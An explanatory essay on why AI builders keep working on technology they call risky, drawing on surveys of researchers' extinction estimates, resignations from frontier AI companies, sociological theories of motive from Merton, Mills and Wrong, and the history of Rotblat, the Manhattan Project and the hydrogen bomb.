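# Why technologists keep building AI they consider risky: ego, military demand, politics and money

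## What is the claim, and what is it meant to explain?

Many of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it may do great harm, yet they keep building it. This is clearest at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. In 2023 their chief executives agreed that the risk of extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, has put the chance that it destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent. Ghaffary reported both figures in September 2026 in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, and remarked that such leaders had warned about the technology for years while pushing it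 forward.

Rigley (2023), in *Oppenheimer As A Timely Warning to the AI Community*, wrote that people continue to build and use AI "blinded by ego and convinced by military, political, or economic necessity". The claim concerns the motives of technologists, meaning the scientists, engineers and managers who take part in making a technology. It is meant to explain why they keep building AI they say they consider risky. This needs explaining only if their worry is sincere and reasonably common, and there are reasons to doubt both.

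### How many builders share the worry

Critics have often dismissed the executives' predictions as marketing, Ghaffary notes. A warning that a product could end the world advertises its power, presents the company as a careful steward, and may bring regulation that suits the firms already in the lead. The suspicion is reasonable when a chief executive is speaking to the public, but harder to hold about what employees write to one another. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which drew on a dozen employees across the leading companies, reports that an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat among colleagues, "It's what we've all been saying." Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, posted that he and others "really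 do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff who had not left endorsed the warning in public.

The puzzle is why people who consider AI risky keep building it, and some of them have described their position on camera. The nonprofit Palisade Research filmed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has published twelve of the interviews. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, called that figure absurdly high, and said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. The interviewees are not typical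 employees, because Palisade found them through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented, as it acknowledges in remarks reported by the Czech site Smartmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

Surveys reach many more people, though most of them work in universities. The broadest series has run four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, now a historical baseline, the research group contacted about 20,000 authors from six leading publication venues, and 2,778 replied, or about 15 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One question asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean as 16.2 per cent, which is higher than the median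 because a minority of respondents chose much larger numbers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported his objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. AI Impacts answers that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5 per cent median. This is a good reply to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint about the wording. AI Impacts did try four wordings and got medians of 5 or 10 per cent, but all four mention extinction. When the same survey asked in two different ways when machines could do all human work,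 the medians were about 69 years apart, a gap that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites as a reason for caution about such polls. The single figures therefore deserve little weight, but the finding that a large share of researchers give a probability well above zero is more reliable.

The latest round of the series took place in December 2024, but its results came out in September 2026. Smartmania reports that the 1,489 answers to the question on extinction or lasting disempowerment had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent. About a tenth of those contacted took part, a lower share than in 2023, so the higher median may be partly due to a change in who replied.

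More recent studies with smaller groups and different definitions of disaster reach similar conclusions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants rate each item anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Such an outcome could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. One of the five risks they rated most severe was that developers or states would race one another and release unsafe systems as a result. Forecasts of the very worst outcomes are lower and depend on how fast AI advances. In the Forecasting Research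 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in mid-2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress is rapid and 2 per cent if it is slow.

None of this amounts to a consensus that AI will end badly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Nearly two thirds thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. A person can hold both opinions without contradiction and may regard the work as a gamble worth taking, whether or not that reasoning is sound.

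Opinion also varies with occupation. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academics. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent also agreed that people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that the risks are overstated, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The ranking of academics and industry could easily change in a larger study, because only about eighteen respondents, a sixth of the sample, worked in industry, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Field also found a broader division, which is more believable, between one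 cluster of respondents who thought of AI as a tool that people can switch off and another who expected it to act on drives of its own. The first group tended to know less about AI safety research.

Many builders, then, keep working on AI because they think the danger is small. The puzzle is why the others continue, and at the frontier companies they are not a fringe. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, eleven of them current or former employees of such companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The companies are also trying to bring this automation about. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's plans include automated researchers that would improve AI further. Builders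 expect more ordinary harms as well. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, most of the 1,334 employees in a poll Anthropic published in October 2026 expected unemployment in the United States to pass 12 per cent in 2030, compared with 4.2 per cent at the time.

At a party, a senior person at a well-known AI start-up told Michael Nielsen, who has worked on AI and spent two years at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that humanity had about a 50 per cent chance of extinction from AI. Nielsen asked why they worked there, and the person replied, "In the meantime I get to have a nice house and car." Nielsen (2023) told the story in *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, a talk before a private screening of Christopher Nolan's film about the physicist who led Los Alamos during the Second World War. The audience included many people who work on AI. He called the exchange an unusually stark version of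 a conversation he had had several times. The justifications he heard sometimes seemed carefully thought out, but all too often they struck him as self-serving or self-deceiving. An unnamed person's remark at a party, perhaps half a joke, is weak evidence of how common the attitude is, but it does show that someone can see the danger, or profess to, and still stay for the salary.

### Rigley's explanation

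The same film had prompted Rigley's article a month earlier, on 30 July 2023. She was then a doctoral student at the University of Southampton, working on environmental ethics, AI ethics and the ethics of AI in defence. She writes that she saw *Oppenheimer* on its opening night and left afraid that, as a researcher in machine ethics, she might one day have contributed to something that cannot be undone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2018 to inform citizens about AI's effects on society, published the article on its site. The article is a short opinion piece and does not draw on a survey, interviews or archival work.

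Some of the harms she has in mind are already happening. Just before the sentence about ego and necessity, she writes that AI takes people's jobs, misinforms them and threatens them every day. She does not think anyone has built AI's equivalent of the atomic bomb yet, but she expects someone to. The "we" in her sentence about ego and necessity includes people who use AI systems as well as those who make them, and she counts herself among them.

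In Rigley's reading of the film, J. Robert Oppenheimer pursues the bomb because power and prestige excite him, persuades himself that making the weapon does not make him responsible for its use, and flinches from pictures of what it did. She writes that the Cold War, the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons all "started with Oppenheimer". That attributes a great deal to one man, and a screenplay is weak evidence about his motives. The physicists' own accounts of their reasons are better evidence.

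Rigley mainly argues against a defence that she says AI developers often use, which is that the technology is not evil, only the people who misuse it. She accepts that today's systems depend on human makers and users, and that the same system can save lives or end them. But she objects that the defence moves from a claim about the technology to a claim about its maker. Even if a tool is harmless until somebody uses it, the person who built it chose to make it available, and could often foresee who would use it. Calling the technology neutral leaves out that choice. However, her argument is about responsibility, and does not explain why people build the technology in the first place.

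To explain why technologists keep building AI they consider risky, the article offers only the phrase about ego and necessity, which combines two different explanations. "Blinded by ego" describes a failure to see the danger. It fits a developer who dismisses the risk, but hardly fits Nielsen's acquaintance or an employee who puts the odds of extinction at one in ten and keeps working. "Convinced by necessity" describes a belief that military, national or market pressures leave no choice, which may be true, false or merely convenient. Rigley names these pressures but doesn't explain how pressure from a government or a market comes to influence a particular engineer's decisions.

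### A fault of character, or a product of institutions

Her sentence therefore allows two readings. On the first, the builders are vain, greedy or wilfully blind, and more scrupulous people in their place would have stopped. On the second, institutions produce the motives, so different people in the same posts would act much alike. The remedy on the first reading is to put better people at the top, but on the second, replacing them would change little unless the terms on which they work changed too.

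An institution in this sense is a set of rules, roles and rewards that outlives its members, such as science, an army or a company. It influences people partly through incentives, which are rewards or penalties that make some actions more attractive than others. For example, The Irish Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public within a year, which gives them a financial reason not to pause. Institutions also have norms, shared expectations about how members should behave, which members enforce through approval and blame. Field and colleagues encountered opposite norms about discussing the "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI designs ever better AI. A doctoral student told them that an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said that their leaders brought it up unprompted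 and encouraged staff to think about it.

Rigley's four pressures can all operate through incentives and norms. Military demand reaches technologists as research funding and contracts with the armed forces. Politics reaches them chiefly through rivalry between states, in the argument that another country will build the technology if theirs does not. Money includes salaries, shares and a company's need to satisfy its investors. Even ego, the wish to be important or to be first, depends partly on others, because prestige comes from other people and a profession decides which achievements earn it.

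Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the readings. One is what happens when people leave and their jobs remain. Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safety work at Anthropic, left in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", NDTV reports. Both companies carried on, which suggests that their course does not depend on any one employee's conscience. But the departures also count against a strict version of the institutional reading, because those who left had faced much the same rewards as the colleagues who stayed. Another kind of evidence is what people do once their stated reason for the work no longer applies, such as when scientists say they are building a weapon only because an enemy may build it first, and the enemy then drops out of the contest.

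A third approach compares people across institutions. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people and found that opinions differed by type of employer. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, academics more often saw fundamental obstacles, and interviewees said that colleagues at similar institutions tended to think as they did. The workplace may have shaped these beliefs, but company researchers also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the frontier companies, in which case the belief came before the job. Interviews at one point in time cannot show which happened more. That would take a record of what the same people thought before they joined and some years afterwards.

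## How can an institution shape what a person wants?

Scientists have long fought over who discovered something first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that most of these fights, which look like vanity from outside, come from the way science rewards people. He was studying credit for discoveries, not dangerous technology, but he faced the same question of whether the behavior came from people's character or their institutions, and he looked for evidence that could decide it.

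### Why scientists fight over who was first

The quarrels go back to the beginnings of modern science. Isaac Newton fought with Robert Hooke over optics and gravitation, and with Gottfried Leibniz over the calculus. Newton and Leibniz agreed that the calculus worked but disagreed about who deserved credit for it. When the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy, set up a committee to judge the dispute, Newton, the Society's president, filled it with his supporters.

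Merton rejected the obvious explanation for scientists' quarrels over dates of discovery, that people are egotistical by nature. He argued that a trait everyone shares cannot explain why members of one profession quarrel so persistently. He took more seriously the idea that science attracts egotistical people, or that the egotistical ones rise to the top. He granted that this might explain "part, but not enough".

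His evidence was that even modest scientists and engineers took part in these disputes. The English chemist Henry Cavendish was painfully shy and the engineer James Watt was reluctant to press his own claims, yet both became involved in a dispute over who first showed that water is a compound. John Couch Adams, who calculated Neptune's position before the planet was discovered, was just as reserved. He became central to an international quarrel over whether he or the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier deserved the credit. If vanity were the main cause of such disputes, we would expect men like these to have stayed out of them.

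The discoverers themselves largely stayed out of these disputes, and other people fought on their behalf. Friends, colleagues and foreign astronomers argued over who had discovered Neptune and the composition of water, although none of them would get the credit for either. Merton allowed that they could take pride in the success of a friend or a countryman, but their own standing was not at stake. Their indignation struck him most. People who are outraged when they have nothing to gain usually believe that somebody has broken a rule. Merton inferred that science had a rule that credit belongs to whoever was first, and that scientists would defend it even for someone else.

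He then asked why science would have this norm. Science as an institution exists to extend knowledge, so scientists most admire original contributions. But once a scientist publishes a result, anyone may use it without asking or paying, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition for having found it. Scientists also rely on recognition to learn whether they have done their job well, because it is hard to judge one's own originality. So even a modest person who cares about being a good scientist has a reason to care about priority.

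Science has an elaborate system for handing out this recognition, which Merton thought drove scientific change, according to the overview *Merton's sociology of science*. A few discoverers get their names attached to a law or a comet, and others receive prizes, medals, seats in academies or a line in the history books. Nearly all of these rewards go to whoever was first. The overview quotes Merton's remark that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people working independently made similar discoveries, sometimes almost simultaneously. A scientist who waits another year to be certain may therefore find that somebody else has published.

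The reward system also helps to explain misconduct. Merton argued that when a profession prizes originality so highly, some members who cannot achieve it honestly may invent or tidy up data, or pass off someone else's work as their own. He thought outright fraud was rare, and that scientists more often falsely accused their rivals of theft. Most scientists feel a milder strain, because their profession also expects them to be humble about their achievements. When Charles Darwin learned in 1858 that Alfred Russel Wallace had independently arrived at natural selection, he admitted in a letter that he had thought himself above caring who was first, but had found that he was not.

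Merton's evidence is good grounds for rejecting the idea that vanity explains everything, but it is weaker at showing how much the norm explains. He collected disputes and did not compare them with cases in which a discoverer let the matter drop, which leave fewer traces in the archives. Cavendish is also an awkward example. Other people drew him into a priority dispute, but he left much of his own research on electricity unpublished, which is odd if science had taught him to want recognition.

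The theory can account for him, though doing so makes it less precise. In an earlier essay, *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942) wrote that scientists learn their norms by precept and example, that sanctions reinforce those norms, and that individuals internalise them "in varying degrees". Someone who internalises a norm makes it part of their conscience, so breaking it feels wrong even when nobody is watching.

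The norms in that essay ask scientists to share their results, to judge a claim without regard to who made it, to put knowledge ahead of personal gain and to withhold belief until the evidence is in. They cover how scientists treat knowledge and one another, but not what other people will do with a discovery. In a note added later, Merton observed that the explosion at Hiroshima had jarred many more scientists into thinking about the social consequences of their work. Before then, a scientist could evidently have a well-developed professional conscience and seldom apply it to questions of harm. This may matter more for AI than the wish to be first, because someone can build a dangerous system while doing everything colleagues expect of a good researcher.

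Merton had also studied how scientists choose their subjects. In 1938 he counted the articles English scientists published in each field between 1665 and 1702, and found that the share in the physical and formal sciences fell while the share in the life sciences rose. He attributed such shifts partly to the wider interests of society. That is plausible, but these totals cannot show whether individual scientists changed their interests or were replaced by people with different ones. The same problem applies to any claim that AI companies have changed what their researchers want.

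### Reasons that a setting accepts

Merton inferred scientists' motives from what they did. Asking people about their motives is easier, and many AI builders have explained theirs, but their answers may be a poor guide to what moves them. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills set out the reasons in his 1940 paper *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive*.

Mills observed that people usually state their motives only when someone questions their conduct or they begin to question it themselves, usually because it is unexpected or there was an obvious alternative. A motive is satisfactory if it settles the question for whoever asked. Each setting has a stock of reasons that its members accept, which Mills called a vocabulary of motive. People learn these vocabularies along with the rules. A mother who tells her child not to be greedy forbids an action and also teaches the child a name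 for the motive behind it and that the motive is bad.

The wording of a question can limit the answers further, since it often offers only two options, such as love or duty. A builder asked whether careful or careless people should develop advanced AI will naturally choose the careful ones, but the question leaves out the possibility that nobody should develop it yet.

Scientific papers show how strongly a setting can filter what people report. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) compared the 900-word article that announced the structure of DNA in 1953 with James Watson's later 40,000-word account of the discovery. The etiquette of scientific writing had limited the article to its intellectual content, so a historian who had only the article would learn nothing about what its authors wanted.

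Mills argued that stated motives affect behaviour and are not just excuses. He wrote that a stated motive may be a lie, but that whoever says so has to prove it. Before acting, people ask themselves how they could justify the act and what others would reply, and they often give up a plan if they can find no acceptable reason for it. Someone who began for one reason may later pick up a second, which can strengthen their resolve or win them allies.

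Mills gave the example of a businessman who joins the Rotary Club and talks about public service. Even if he is really after profit, as a cynic would say, that language influences what he does once he can no longer do business without appealing to public service. Mills added that a person who plays a part long enough often becomes what he at first only wanted to seem. An AI company that adopted the language of safety to reassure the public could likewise become bound by it, because its employees would repeat the words and expect their managers to honour them.

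His remarks on war apply more closely to people who have doubts but carry on. He argued that the motives that accompany a war do not cause it and differ from one war to the next, but they keep people taking part. The reasons people at an AI company give for their work could have a similar effect. They may have had little to do with why the founders started the company, yet still explain how an engineer with misgivings keeps working there.

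Builders' explanations are therefore good evidence of what their colleagues and audience will accept, but weaker evidence of why they took the job. The explanations can also vary with the listener. Michael Nielsen's acquaintance could mention a nice house and car at a party, but would hardly have given that reason to a journalist or a parliamentary committee. The reason given at the party was not necessarily the true one, since some explanations are also more acceptable than others at a party, and cynicism about one's employer is well received there.

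Mills saw little sense in looking behind the words for a "real" motive, because an investigator who digs deeper finds only more words, such as what the person said to friends or wrote in a diary. Murphy (2004), in *Anticipatory Accounts*, wrote that Mills wanted to analyze the reasons people give without the commonsense assumption that those reasons reflect a person's state of mind before acting. Campbell (1991), in *Reexamining Mills on Motive*, blamed this approach for sociology's later neglect of motive. Max Weber, a founder of the discipline, had wanted to know what an action meant to the person doing it, and sociologists had replaced that question with the study of how people talk about motives.

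Campbell's complaint is persuasive in the case of AI. Suppose two engineers say they build AI to make it safer, but only one would quit on learning that their work made it more dangerous. This difference matters a great deal, and studying the phrase they share would not reveal it, though their later behaviour might. Neel Nanda has said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. His statement is useful because it gives a condition under which his behaviour should change.

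### Selection, socialisation and incentives

An institution can be connected with its members' motives in at least three ways. It may select people, by attracting and keeping those who already share its goals. It may socialise them, changing what they want after they arrive. Or it may leave their wishes as they were and rely on incentives. Merton's paper contains all three. He allowed that science may select egotistical people, he thought scientists internalised the norm of originality, and he described the prizes that give scientists an incentive to come first.

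Consider a researcher who finishes a doctorate in machine learning and joins a frontier AI company. Like many in the surveys, this person thinks there is about a one in twenty chance that AI will cause human extinction. Three years later, they are still at the company, helping to train larger models.

If selection were the explanation, the researcher would always have thought a one-in-twenty risk worth taking, and the company would not have had to persuade anyone. Classmates who gave the same odds but found them intolerable would not have applied, or would have resigned within a year.

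If socialisation was at work, the researcher arrived with serious doubts about the job and gradually lost them. The colleagues they most admired treated building frontier models as the responsible course, and praised people who spoke and worked accordingly. The researcher came to a different view of what a decent person should do about the risk, even if they still put it at one in twenty.

Incentives could keep the same researcher in the job without easing any of their doubts. The salary is high, the shares may become valuable, and few other employers can offer as much computing power. The researcher complains to friends, says nothing at work and stays. Taken alone, this explanation resembles the "amoral calculator" model, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan criticised as a poor account of how organisations go wrong. But incentives include approval and interesting problems as well as money,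 and a person may respond to them without consciously weighing gain against harm.

These accounts lead to different expectations about what an observer would find.

| | Before joining | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already more willing to build risky AI than classmates who go elsewhere | Opinions stay much the same, and people who disagree leave early | Opinions are the same as on arrival |
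| Socialisation | No more willing than those classmates | Opinions move towards those of colleagues, in private as well as in public | The new opinions last, and fade slowly if at all |
| Incentives | No more willing than those classmates, but perhaps keener on what the job offers | Conduct and public statements change, while private opinions do not | Conduct and public statements change again once the rewards stop |

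Real careers are harder to interpret than the table suggests, partly because departures can look like persuasion. Imagine that a company hires 100 researchers, half of them comfortable with the work and half uneasy. Over three years, 10 of the comfortable researchers and 30 of the uneasy ones leave. Of the 60 who remain, 40 are comfortable, so the comfortable share has risen from a half to two thirds although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing new staff with long-serving staff in a survey would make it look as if the company had persuaded people, when it had not.

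An institution can also influence people before they join and after they leave. A student who hopes to work at a company may start to adopt its outlook years before applying, so that socialisation by the industry looks like selection by the employer. A former employee who still owns shares or wants another job in the field is still subject to the industry's incentives, so silence after a resignation may reflect either agreement or prudence.

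People who resign in protest are also a poor sample for testing how a job affects people, because they left over a disagreement. People who leave for unrelated reasons, such as a partner finding work in another city or the company closing their team, would be a better sample. To test the effect of joining, researchers could compare applicants the company hired with applicants it narrowly rejected. Both groups wanted the same job at the same time, so if their opinions diverged over the following years, the job would be the most likely reason.

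Selection, social norms and incentives probably work together. The "deep believers" who leave universities for the frontier companies are a case of selection. But once there are enough of them in an office, they set the norms for less committed newcomers, and their approval becomes an incentive in itself. It still matters which effect is largest, because hiring people with more varied opinions would work best against selection and do little about incentives.

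### Are people that easily moulded?

The American sociologist Dennis Wrong thought his colleagues overestimated how much institutions shape people. In a 1961 article, he attacked what he called the oversocialized conception of man. One of his main targets was Talcott Parsons, a leading American theorist of the time. Wrong started from a question posed by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes: why do people mostly keep to the rules when they could often get what they want by force or fraud? Sociologists had answered that people internalise social norms and crave the good opinion of others. Wrong objected that such people would have nothing in them that could resist. Hobbes's question would then no longer arise, because it would be unclear why anyone would ever break a rule.

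He thought that sociologists had borrowed the idea of internalisation from Sigmund Freud but missed its point. They used it to mean that someone has learned a norm and obeys it. In Freud's theory, internalising a norm means only that a person will feel guilty about breaking it. Whether they obey depends on how strong that guilt is compared with their other desires, and some of the people who obey most strictly feel the most guilt. Freud also believed that many people never develop much of a conscience and behave well only when they might be caught.

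If Wrong's distinction is correct, a researcher can have a real conscience about the danger of AI, feel bad about building it and keep doing so. Critics often argue that builders who say they are worried cannot be sincere, because a person who believed in the danger would stop. That argument assumes that anyone who holds a norm will follow it.

The evidence that people crave approval was stronger. Wrong mentioned studies showing that factory workers respond more to their workmates' opinions than to purely economic incentives, that friends and relatives sway voters more than campaign debates do, and that soldiers fight harder beside their comrades than for a cause. He accepted these findings but objected when sociologists turned them into a theory of human nature, because the theory left out the desire for material comfort and sex, and the pursuit of power. By power he chiefly meant a means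 of imposing one's view of things on other people.

Wrong argued that people are, in his phrase, social but never fully socialised. "Socialisation" can mean the process by which everyone becomes a human being through contact with others, or the way a particular society passes on its culture. Everyone is socialised in the first sense, but it does not follow that the norms of their society, let alone those of their employer, have moulded them completely.

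An institutional explanation survives much of this criticism. Selection works only if people arrive with stable opinions and keep them. Incentives depend on the material interests that Wrong wanted to restore. His criticism does apply to socialisation, but Merton had already conceded that scientists internalise norms to different degrees. His account of fraud depends on this, because a scientist who forges data wants the reward for originality more than they respect the rule of honesty. An institutional theory can also claim only that most people in a certain post will come to act in a certain way, and expect some to refuse.

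However, this defence makes the theory harder to refute. If researchers who stay have absorbed the company's norms and those who resign have absorbed them imperfectly, the theory fits any outcome. To make it testable, a sociologist would have to predict which opinions should change, in what proportion of new staff and over what period. If many long-serving staff then resigned, despite being paid and praised throughout, that would count against the claim that the company had taught them to share its goals.

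## What kept the atomic bomb scientists at work?

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944 there were signs that Germany had given up trying, and in May 1945 it surrendered. The work went on, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

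### The physicist who left

In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Rotblat had also hesitated to join. A Polish physicist, he came to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick and realised that year that a bomb might be possible. He told the historian Martin Sherwin, in *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* (1989), that he agonised for months over whether to work on one. On a visit home in August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who said he would not work on a bomb himself but that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland. Rotblat decided that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he took the idea to Chadwick.

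Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, in January 1944 and left the project within the year. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) was his first published explanation of why. In the extract that an American nuclear museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. They were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also told Rotblat that he expected a nuclear arms race after the war. In October, Chadwick brought news from intelligence sources that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and Rotblat asked to go home.

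After Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file of supposed evidence that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him to Santa Fe, where he had been visiting a young woman in distress, with Chadwick's permission but against the security rules. They had also invented conversations, but the dates they gave made these easy to disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. While he was travelling to the ship, a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared from a train, and he never recovered it. He later moved into medical physics and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear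 weapons.

His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was really leaving. He had been ordered to keep quiet, so his example could not influence them as it otherwise might have.

Sherwin asked Rotblat why he had acted differently from people who knew much the same things. Rotblat answered that reactions vary in any large group, and somebody has to be at the extreme. He also felt unusually responsible because he believed he had started the British work on the bomb. His circumstances may have helped too. He reported to Chadwick rather than to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and had always planned to return to Europe, so he had less to lose than an American physicist hoping for a post at an American university.

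### Why the others stayed

Rotblat pieced together his colleagues' reasons from conversations, some before he announced his departure and others much later. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Those who gave it thought that any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the first test. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and intended to work against its further use once peace came. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped when Germany was no longer a factor, but were afraid that saying so would damage their careers.

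Rotblat thought all these people belonged to a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that the majority had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it.

Fear for a career is a plain incentive. The hope of saving American lives is more interesting, because it replaced the fear of Germany as a reason for doing the same work. C. Wright Mills had observed that people can pick up a second motive after acting on a first. The new motive was not necessarily an excuse, since the war in the Pacific was still killing people every day. But although beating Germany to the bomb had been a reason for these scientists to join, their staying did not depend on it. Both they and the scientists who stayed out of curiosity put off the moral question until the bomb existed, and by then the government no longer needed their help to use it.

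This is Rotblat's own recollection, published forty years after the event. He gave no names or numbers, and it is hard to see how he could have known what the silent majority felt. Many of his colleagues may also still have believed that they were racing Germany when he left, so their decision to stay is a weaker test of their motives than it seems. Sherwin, who had written a book about the project, was surprised to hear that anyone at Los Alamos knew about the German failure as early as October 1944. He understood that firm evidence came later, from an Allied mission that investigated German research, and that it took much longer to reach the laboratory. Rotblat was sure of the date, but he had heard the news privately from Chadwick, who saw high-level intelligence.

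The scientists' fear of a German bomb was genuine, though mistaken. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) includes testimony from 1954 in which John Lansdale, a wartime security officer, still maintained that Germany had been far ahead. For most of the scientists, it is therefore fairer to ask why they stayed after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, about ten weeks before the first test. Someone who had worked toward that test for two years might well have stayed to see it, and leaving would hardly have slowed the project.

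### The hydrogen bomb

Four years later some of the same scientists did advise their government not to build a weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In the autumn of 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusing light ones. Its designers expected the hydrogen bomb to be up to 1,000 times as powerful.

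The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported such an effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the Super should never be produced and might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately that it was evil in any light, and suggested inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it.

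These advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report they asked for more effort on atomic weapons for tactical use, against armies on a battlefield. The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, stressed in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the Super was the only type they opposed. Oppenheimer later contributed to Project Vista, a study for the army in 1951 and 1952, where he argued that small atomic bombs could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. His later reputation as a dove is misleading, because he wanted weapons that the United States would feel able to use.

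His objections to the Super were also partly technical. In the 1949 design, an atomic bomb would start a fusion reaction that was supposed to spread along a tube of fuel, but nobody knew whether it would. The design also seemed to need a lot of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in nuclear reactors, and each gram of tritium meant making about 80 grams less plutonium. Gordon Dean, who chaired the commission from 1950, later testified that building one hydrogen bomb might have meant giving up between 20 and 80 plutonium bombs. Even so, the committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even, given an imaginative and concerted effort.

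President Truman rejected the advice. According to The New York Review of Books, he announced in early 1950 that the commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb would squeeze the fusion fuel to a very high density before it ignited. The first full test, in November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs.

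Oppenheimer explained why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb at a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. He said the 1949 plan had been "a tortured thing", so it was possible to argue against having the weapon even if it could be built. The 1951 plan was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and the only remaining question was what to do with the bomb once the country had it. Elsewhere in the hearing he said he saw such things this way in general, and that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

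People often quote the remark to show that scientists will build whatever fascinates them. It does resemble the curiosity Rotblat described, and the decision to build first and argue later. But Oppenheimer's accusers were suggesting that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb for disloyal reasons. It was much safer for him to admit to a technical objection that disappeared when the design improved than to a lasting moral one. Mills would have expected the setting to affect which reason Oppenheimer gave.

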